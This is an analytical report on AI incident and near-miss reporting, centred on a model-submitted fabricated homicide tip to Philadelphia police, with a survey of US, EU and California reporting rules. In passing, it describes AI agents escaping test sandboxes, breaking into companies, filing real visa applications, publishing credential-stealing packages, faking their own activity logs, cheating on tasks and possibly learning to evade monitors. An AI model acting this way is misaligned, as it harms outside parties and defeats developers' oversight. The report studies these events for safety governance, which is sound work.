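# Near-miss reporting for AI systems and the missing record of what near-misses lead to

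## What a near-miss is, and who sees what follows it

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. Near-miss reporting means recording such events, finding out why they happened and changing something so that the next one does not end worse. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have done this for decades. AI companies started recently, mostly after being embarrassed. Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* names Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot among the laboratories that have disclosed since July 2026 that their models escaped their test environments.

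Finding out what a near-miss led to is unusually hard with AI. The company that holds the record of what a model did often has no record of the consequences, because they fall on somebody else. A small case from the summer of 2026 shows how this happens.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site Philadelphia's police run to collect tips about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages concerned a homicide. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions barred logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,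 but did not cover ordinary forms.

So the model wrote as a witness might, saying that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. But the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal points out. The model also asked the police to get in touch, though it had left the name and contact fields blank.

Anonymous messages were normal on that site. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police launch website to help find suspects in unsolved murders* (2019) reported that a deputy commissioner promised at the launch that tips could be completely anonymous. The department's Real-Time Crime Center was to receive each tip and pass it quickly to the Homicide Unit, but this one was stopped by the spam filter.

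Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It shut down the testing process, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic and the police both went public on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, including the nine between Anthropic finding the submission and telling the police.

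The department learned of the incident only from Anthropic's notice. Officers then searched the site's tip records, found the message and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and had gone no further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. For more than eleven weeks, each organisation had only part of the record. Anthropic had the transcript, the step-by-step record of the model's run, which included the page, the instructions and the exact words sent, but it could not tell from this whether a detective had acted on the tip. The police had the message and the record of what happened to it, but no sign that an AI had written it.

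### From hazard to harm event

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adapt a vocabulary for cases like this from safety science. They divide an incident's lifecycle into four stages. The first is a hazard, meaning conditions or capabilities that make a system able to cause harm. A hazardous situation arises when the hazard meets an environment in which it could do damage. A harm event follows if the system's contact with that environment causes harm, and a near-miss follows if it could have but did not, generally because of some circumstance beyond the system's control. Their example of a near-miss is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms take down before it spreads.

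In Philadelphia, the hazard was a model that would make up a witness statement as sample text, combined with a list of rules with a gap in it. The situation began when Anthropic connected them to live websites. The near-miss came at 11:27 p.m. A harm event would have taken several more steps: a reviewer passing on the tip, a detective spending days on it, and perhaps the police questioning a stranger because the made-up statement placed "someone" on a particular street.

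Wei and Heim separate hazard from situation because, in their view, risk materialises only once a system comes into contact with something outside itself. For most reporting, "hazard" can cover both stages. It means any condition, such as a flaw in a model or its set-up, that can lead to a near-miss or a harm event. The harm may be to people, property, rights or the environment.

Safety engineers use the term "barrier" for anything that stops an event from going on to cause harm, such as a piece of software, a permission check or a person who refuses. At least three barriers stood between the tip and harm: a spam filter, the human review that every tip must pass before it goes out for follow-up, and investigators who look for corroboration. The police spokesman quoted in PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) described a tip as "a lead to assess",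 not an established fact. The event tested only the filter, and officials did not explain why the filter caught the message. If it reacted to the empty name and contact fields, a tip with an invented name as well as an invented sighting might have reached a human reviewer, who would have had to judge a vague, plausible and entirely fictitious statement on its merits.

The definition depends on what an event did or could have done, regardless of why it happened. Wei and Heim call this an effects-based definition. Other writers on AI incidents prefer cause-based definitions, which use words like "failure" or "error". Under those, one would have to decide whether Claude malfunctioned, which is debatable. Its task was to make up examples, its rules did not forbid forms, and Anthropic's reading of the transcript, as Search Engine Journal relays it, is that the model seemed to be producing example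 content and was not trying to deceive anyone. An effects-based definition doesn't require settling that question, because a false statement went to a homicide tip line either way. The drawback is that the definition is broad. Wei and Heim admit that it is not ready for practical use as it stands and that the field has no agreed definition. Legal definitions set different boundaries again.

A more serious problem is that Wei and Heim define a near-miss as an event that did *not* cause harm, so somebody has to know the outcome before they can apply the definition. Until the police opened their records in October, nobody could have said whether the tip was a near-miss or a harm event. Outcomes are usually unknown in this way for AI systems, so a usable definition has to refer to what people know. A near-miss would then be an event that could have caused harm and that nobody knows to have caused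 any. But some of the events filed under that definition will be harm events that nobody has discovered.

### Why other industries study near-misses

Accidents are rare in well-run industries, so an airline or hospital that learned only from accidents would have few cases to learn from, and people would have been injured or killed in each one. Near-misses are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm.

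The case for studying near-misses depends on their frequency and on the claim that they grow from the same weaknesses as accidents, with only a late barrier or luck preventing harm. If a nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials and notices in time, the same confusing labels could still kill a patient when a colleague doesn't notice. Where near-misses and accidents share causes, a near-miss reveals the weakness without anyone being harmed. But if serious accidents have causes of their own, an organisation can collect thousands of near-misses without learning what causes those accidents. Wei and Heim cite research from 1999 which found that reducing near-misses can also reduce harm events, which gives some support to the shared-cause view. They suggest that if AI incidents occur in proportions like those of healthcare and other industries, AI near-misses may prove similarly valuable,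 though nobody has yet shown that they do.

The Philadelphia case fits the shared-cause view well enough, because the gap in the instructions was not specific to murder or Philadelphia. The page was chosen at random, so the same model could have sent an invented allegation to a child-protection service or a professional licensing board, and some of those organizations will have weaker filters on the forms they receive.

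But the older fields have an advantage, because the person who reports a near-miss already knows the outcome. A pilot who reports a near-collision has landed the plane, and a nurse who catches the wrong vial knows that the patient never received it. So readers can learn from a single report both what went wrong and what stopped it from getting worse. Anthropic's transcript could show only what went wrong, in this case that the rules needed a line about forms. It was left to the police to find out whether a barrier held, which one, and whether it would hold again.

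### Four parties and what each can see

Four parties matter in tracing an AI event. The developer trains the model and usually offers access to it. The deployer uses the model in its own product or work. The user gives the system instructions or reads its output. The recipient is an outside person or organisation that an output or action reaches, whether or not they chose to deal with an AI.

In Philadelphia, Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, and the police were the recipient. More often, these roles are split among more parties. For example, a software firm builds a booking assistant on another developer's model, a traveller uses it, and a small hotel receives a cancellation that the assistant should not have sent.

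| Party | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's inputs, outputs and actions, where it keeps the records and may read them | What anybody did with an output after it left |
| Deployer | How its product used the output; complaints from its own customers | The model's training and test history; effects on outsiders |
| User | What appeared on the screen, and what they themselves did next | Steps the system took out of view; whether others met the same fault |
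| Recipient | What arrived, and what followed from it | That an AI sent it, which model it was, and why |

Some of these parties get more information than others. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI complaints follow the same pattern, most will go to deployers, fewer to developers, who could fix the model, and fewest to regulators. The gap between deployer and developer is narrower for the big chatbots, whose developers also run the service, and wider for products that other firms build on their models.

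Additional observers help, though perhaps more by adding details to known events than by reporting new ones. In US aviation, most reports of wildlife strikes on aircraft come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Combining reports is even more necessary for AI events, because the developer's record usually ends when the output is sent.

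The recipient's row in the table also overstates what recipients see, because it holds only if they notice what happened. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that of three companies whose systems Claude models broke into during tests, two had not noticed. A false tip is even harder to recognise because it looks like any other tip. In this case, the police had the tip in their records all along but had no reason to open it.

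### What "no harm" can mean

An event may be labeled "no harm" because somebody ruled harm out, because somebody looked for harm and found none, or because nobody looked. An incident log with a single box for "no known harm" records all three cases the same way.

To rule out harm, someone has to be able to see where the chain of events ended, as the Philadelphia police could. They found the message marked as spam and confirmed that it had never gone to the Real-Time Crime Center, so they could rule out that an investigator had followed a false lead because of it. But officials said in Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* that fabricated tips create risks even when a filter blocks them, and the city's lawyers, its technology office and the mayor's staff have all had to spend time on this one. A claim to have ruled out harm should therefore specify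 which harm it means.

Looking for harm and finding none is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the search. In the same police statement, the department said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to its systems. Few people would have expected an ordinary web form to lead to such access, so that finding is easy to believe. Searches of a developer's own records can be less dependable. When Anthropic announced the three break-ins in July, its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. That search was for events rather than their consequences, but in either case, a report of finding nothing is informative only if it comes with an account of where somebody looked.

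There are also events that nobody has checked. The Philadelphia tip was one of these for more than eleven weeks. If someone had asked Anthropic in August whether Claude had ever misled a police force, it could truthfully have said that it knew of no such case, but that would not have been evidence that there were none. An expert quoted by Reuters, whose view appears in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is only a suspicion, but a lack of reports doesn't count against it, because events that nobody has examined would not produce any.

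Public statements tend not to distinguish between these states. Anthropic's October report, which covered the tip and other unintended actions on outside websites, concluded that the cases identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" (quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The recipient of the tip checked, and the description is accurate as far as the investigation goes. For the other cases, readers cannot tell whether the organisations concerned examined their own systems or Anthropic inferred the impact from its side of the exchange.

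An event can also move from one state to another, sometimes quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. The police then took at most two days to establish where the message had ended up, and had announced the answer by 9 October. Most of the time went into getting the question to the people who could answer it. They could answer it only because the message still existed. Many email services delete spam after a month. If the tip site had done the same, the message would have been gone by the time Anthropic called, and the police would have had much less evidence for ruling anything out.

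## Deciding which events to record and which the law requires to be reported

Someone who finds an odd event in a log has to decide whether to record it, usually before anyone knows how it ended. Anthropic was in that position on 28 September, when it had found the Philadelphia tip but had not yet spoken to the police. The rule for deciding can be based on the harm an event did, the harm it could have done, or whether the system crossed a limit set for it. Most legal reporting duties so far are based on harm done, so they leave out nearly all near-misses.

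### Harm done, harm possible, limits crossed

Recording only events that caused harm produces fewer, more serious cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took this approach in 2024. It defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. This definition excludes near-misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers both undiscovered flaws in models and narrow escapes, which safety engineers would classify separately.

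The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also covers possible harm, accepting any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" lets editors include a case before anyone has proved it. But almost any error could have hurt somebody in some circumstances, so sensible reviewers will disagree about which errors count as near harm. Public collections also depend on somebody making the event public. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, makes this part of its definition, which excludes near-misses recorded only in a developer's logs.

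A rule based on limits can be applied without knowing what followed, because whoever holds the instructions and the transcript can compare what the system was allowed to do with what it did. But agents also cross limits in trivial ways. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. A system can also do something dangerous without crossing any limit. If a nurse asks a chatbot for a child's dose and it gives ten times the right amount, it has made an error in a task it was asked to do.

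Whichever rule an organisation picks, it also has to decide what counts as one event. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site, one in May and 19 in August. Those could count as one event, two or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count events among the field's open problems, and the choice affects any comparison of companies' totals.

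### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a definition based on limits. Their guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains.

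According to the National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or keep humans in charge of it. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authority, making unauthorised financial transactions and contacting outside parties without permission. An SI control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

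So the agencies measure a near-miss by its distance from a loss of control, while Wei and Heim measure it by its distance from harm. An agent that breaks out of a test, looks around a stranger's server and leaves without damaging anything has had a near-miss in the ordinary sense, but under the guidance this is a full incident. An agent that tries to break out and fails would be a control near-miss. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance counts an event whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. He thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The model's task was to fill in a practice form, and when the practice page failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, but this doesn't affect the classification.

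The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If a criminal uses hidden text on a web page to tell an agent to send money (prompt injection), and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the transfer as instructed. It may be a cybersecurity incident, but it isn't primarily a control incident.

There is good reason to exclude events caused by an adversary, since a model that departs from its task unprompted needs different repairs from one that somebody has tricked. But the victim loses the same money either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion also slows sorting, because somebody has to rule out an adversary before classifying the event. An organisation that waits for the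 classification before opening a record may never open one, so it would do better to record the event first and add the cause once it is known.

The guidance also sets out ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls on the assumption that agents will find the gaps in them, and get staff ready through risk assessments and drills.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity at every layer of the system, and test the monitors themselves.
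- **Respond:** keep evidence, shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The reporting practices matter most for unknown outcomes. Under them, developers should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. Notified parties then know what to look for in their own records, as the Philadelphia police did in October. The practices also encourage developers to send information on incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA after meeting any legal duties.

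All ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so little in them would apply to a hospital with a faulty chatbot. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That guidance would be more relevant to a chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

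### European duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some medical and hiring software, to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near-misses lead to none of these, so Article 73 does not require providers to report them. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report any other serious incident.

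These deadlines may not yet bind every such provider. The Act as passed set August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. The European Commission put draft guidelines on the article out for consultation in September 2025, but that November it proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems and set their providers' main obligations. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the reporting duty would apply to almost nobody until those rules took effect.

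Article 55 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, as Claude and GPT do. If their models pose "systemic risk", developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

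Article 55 borrows its definition of "serious incident" from the rules for finished systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, apply it to the best-known case of the summer, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Only the "serious harm to property" criterion could plausibly apply, but lawyers seem to read "property" in this context as physical objects, in which case OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in.

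The Commission has tried to close this gap without changing the law. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, it treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to sending a first report within five days if their model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. Neither document is legally binding on developers or courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in its guidelines.

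OpenAI signed the code and told the AI Office about what happened at Hugging Face. It did not report an event in May in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch suspect that legal uncertainty explains part of the difference. The definition alone probably doesn't explain it, because stealing credentials is about as close to a cybersecurity breach as what happened at Hugging Face.

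On the usual reading, the Act also applies only to models on the EU market. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident came under the Act through a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. A similar breach by unreleased models alone might go unreported. It is unsettled whether near-misses are reportable. The two lawyers want the AI Office to confirm that a near-miss is reportable when it indicates a material increase in a model's systemic risk.

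### California's threshold

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computation used to train them, to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
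- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

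A developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public sees only an annual aggregate of the reports.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither official is reported to have gone through the four categories, but it isn't hard to see how the office could have reached that conclusion.

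Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so deception is the only remaining ground for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine its conditions one at a time. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely used every available means to finish the task. Deception looks easier to establish now, because outside investigators found in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

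KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the statute's exclusion for tests as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. Their reading seems stronger, because the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to draw out hacking skills in a closed environment.

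The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the developer has to conclude that the behaviour shows a *materially* greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face breach met it, so the officials' answer is defensible on the text. But a company can then know that its agents broke into another business and not tell the state, as long as it interprets this condition in its own favour.

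Under SB 53's one other reporting channel, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This covers only the assessments a developer makes, so a developer that does fewer has less to report.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since moved to widen the law. In September he asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are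 proposals, and SB 53's four categories still determine which incidents must be reported until the legislature changes them.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition, as does Illinois's SB 315. The three laws therefore have the same gap, unless regulators in New York or Illinois interpret the definition more broadly. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it required reports within 72 hours and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

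In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But the announcement included no penalties and no stated way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. About a week later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, developers have no published threshold for deciding which incidents to report.

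### Three events tested against each definition

The table applies these definitions to the Philadelphia tip, the Hugging Face breach and the wrong dose. For the wrong dose, we assume that the nurse notices the error and the patient never receives the drug.

| Definition or duty | Philadelphia tip | Hugging Face breach | Wrong dose caught by a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Near-miss | Harm event | Near-miss |
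| OECD "incident" | No, as far as anyone knows | Probably, if the cost to Hugging Face counts as harm to property | No |
| OECD "hazard" | Yes | Yes, before it became an incident | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as near harm | Yes | Yes, if somebody submits it |
| US "control incident" | Probably: an unauthorised message to an outside party | Yes | No: the chatbot crossed no limit |
| US "control near-miss" | Perhaps, if the action was not "significant" | No: it was a full incident | No |
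| EU Article 73 | No | No: not a high-risk system, and no qualifying harm | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, read with the guidelines and code | No | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| SB 53 (RAISE and Illinois use the same definition) | No | No, according to California officials | No |
| White House demand | Unclear | Yes, by any ordinary meaning of "incident" | Unlikely |

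The Philadelphia entry for "control incident" is "probably" because Anthropic's rules did not forbid ordinary forms. But the agencies' definition includes implicit limits, and a developer inventing example tasks presumably did not want its model to contact a homicide unit. Whether one message that ended up in a spam filter counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement.

The wrong dose is the most ordinary of the three events, and it meets no legal trigger in the table. If the nurse had missed the error and the patient had died, Article 73 would require a report, provided the chatbot counted as a high-risk system. SB 53 still would not, because a wrong answer to a routine question involves no theft of weights, loss of control or deception, and one death is far below fifty. The state laws also cover only frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier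 Models*, argue that rules limited to the largest developers miss openly available models and the many agents that other firms build. A hospital's chatbot could easily be among the systems these rules miss.

### Triggers that depend on an unknown outcome

The duty to report harm falls on the developer, who can normally see what the model did but not whether it hurt anybody. The period for reporting starts when the developer discovers the incident. If an event counts as an incident only when it causes harm, a developer that never hears of the harm never discovers an incident, so the reporting period never starts.

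If the Philadelphia tip had got past the filter, a detective might have followed it up, and officers might have stopped a man who fit some description and hurt him in a struggle. Anthropic would still have found the submission on 28 September, and its transcript would still have ended where the form was sent. The police would have known that a man was injured but not that an AI wrote the tip. Under a rule triggered by injury, Anthropic could have complied in good faith and reported nothing, because it would not have known about the injury. The rule would have failed in the kind of case its drafters had in mind, where serious harm has occurred.

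Arnold and Llerena raise a related problem with SB 53's deception category, under which someone must judge whether an event shows greater risk to the public before filing the first report. Judging this often takes information that nobody has at the start and that reporting is supposed to produce.

A harm trigger also discourages developers from checking for harm, because calling the recipient may reveal an injury that they would then have to report, and they have no such duty if they don't call. Even developers acting in good faith may put off these calls, because calling strangers about events that were probably harmless is tedious.

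Regulators can avoid the problem by choosing triggers that the developer can observe. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes this. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. LawAI would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage wilful blindness.

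This would have caught the Hugging Face breach on the first day. It might not have caught the tip, since the model did not obviously bypass any control. It would not have caught the wrong dose, because a transcript containing one looks to the developer like any other medical conversation unless somebody checks the arithmetic. Hospitals may be better placed than developers to record such errors, because both the error and the patient are there.

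### Whether to make near-miss reports compulsory

Zaheed Kara argues for mandatory reporting in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Several places already had reporting laws when the summer's incidents happened, but the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. Kara takes this as a sign that the laws have important gaps. The first of the brief's seven recommendations is to extend mandatory reporting to near-misses, and the second is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Others deal with attribution, independent investigations and making sure developers fix what failed.

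The argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporting penalises candour. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If every developer has to report, a report is weaker evidence that its sender is unusually careless.

Opponents can object that if every failed attempt to get past a restriction counts as a near-miss, a large developer might produce more reports than any agency could read. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about a federal bill that would require developers to report loss of control even when it causes no harm. Its writer reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test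 environment, and expects that such environments will always leak.

The TechRadar column counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at four laboratories between July and October, and a wider tally by the same writer exceeds 80. An agency could read 80 reports in an afternoon or two. The true number of incidents is surely higher, since these are only the ones that somebody found and made public. About half of them reached an outside party, which suggests that the volume of reports depends heavily on whether the duty covers failed attempts or only actions that reach outsiders.

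Vagueness is a harder objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a comparison with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. "Near-miss" is vaguer than "cyber incident" because it depends on what might have happened. LawAI proposes listing observable events and adding a catch-all for near-misses and other incidents that the developer itself believes bear materially on public safety, public health or national security. Developers then don't have to guess what a regulator thinks. But the decision is left to them, and they usually don't know what an event led to, which makes it easy to consider the event immaterial.

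The cost of the paperwork seems like the weakest objection to required reporting. A report under SB 53 needs little more than a date and a short description. Where more detail is required, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the event, or report less urgent cases periodically. Searching old transcripts for near-misses takes more work than reporting them, but a developer that doesn't search may not know about the near-misses it has had.

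Legal exposure deters companies from reporting candidly. A candid report shows what failed, who knew about it and when, which Hoefer notes could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. The National Law Review's article on the October guidance advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve what legal protection they can. A duty to report could then lead companies to disclose as little as the law allows. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours to shield companies that report early and frankly.

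One supporter of a federal database suggested to Bloomberg Government that reports be compulsory for grave events and voluntary for near-misses. This compromise seems reasonable for failed attempts inside a test environment, where the developer can see the whole event and nobody outside is waiting for information. It works badly once an action has reached a stranger, because nobody can tell whether the event was grave or a near-miss until the developer and the recipient have compared records. The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for those events, even when they look harmless to the developer. Such a report should at least name the recipient and state whether anyone has asked them what happened, but SB 53 doesn't require either.

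## Finding near-misses in a developer's own records

A developer can't fulfill a duty to report an event until someone finds it. To find events, the developer can log what its models do, run automatic monitors over the log, have a second model or a person check what the monitors flag, and listen to staff and users who notice something odd. If these methods miss an event, the developer can still search its old records, which is how Anthropic found its four break-ins.

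### What the log has to hold

Reviewers cannot later find an event that left no trace in the log. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators need the log to record, including how users interacted with the system, what an agent did, and any changes to its task or permissions. If the log omits permissions, a reviewer can see that an agent made a payment but not whether anyone had allowed it to.

Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes the company's August risk report, a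 setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. For eleven months, anyone who looked for flags from those platforms would have found none, regardless of what the contractors did.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them. It had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms, but someone would have had to read unflagged ones to learn what Sonnet 5 had missed. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now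 more likely.

### Flags and second reviews

Because people cannot read logs of this size, software goes through them first. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers typically do this in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as the system runs. Slower classifiers then examine what the filters flag, and other monitors periodically search pooled logs for faults the fast filters may miss. More sensitive monitors find more events but also raise more alarms for people to check. Aviation and other high-risk industries build near-miss detection into their monitoring systems, but Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

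Monitors also miss events in activity they aren't set up to cover. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, especially those built by outside firms. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common faults, but reviewing one transcript in ten leaves a 90% chance of missing an event that happens in only one run.

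In August, Anthropic added a real-time monitor. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company changed the version it uses during training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

Someone has to decide whether each flag is real, and that decision can be wrong. Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. A typical flaw is a task that the model can pass by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins. The reviewers had a heavy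 workload, because by the spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments then in use. A wrongly dismissed flag may do more damage than a missing one, because the next reviewer will see that someone has already checked.

### What people notice and monitors don't

Some events are discovered only because a person notices them. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

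Part of the difference arises because the AI services were less mature. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. But AI services also fail in ways that ordinary monitors cannot detect. A monitor can count failed requests and slow responses, but a request still counts as completed when the model returns fluent nonsense. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported these cases. Bad output of this kind, including failures of the content filters, made up 14.5% of the serious incidents they studied in depth. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported on AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

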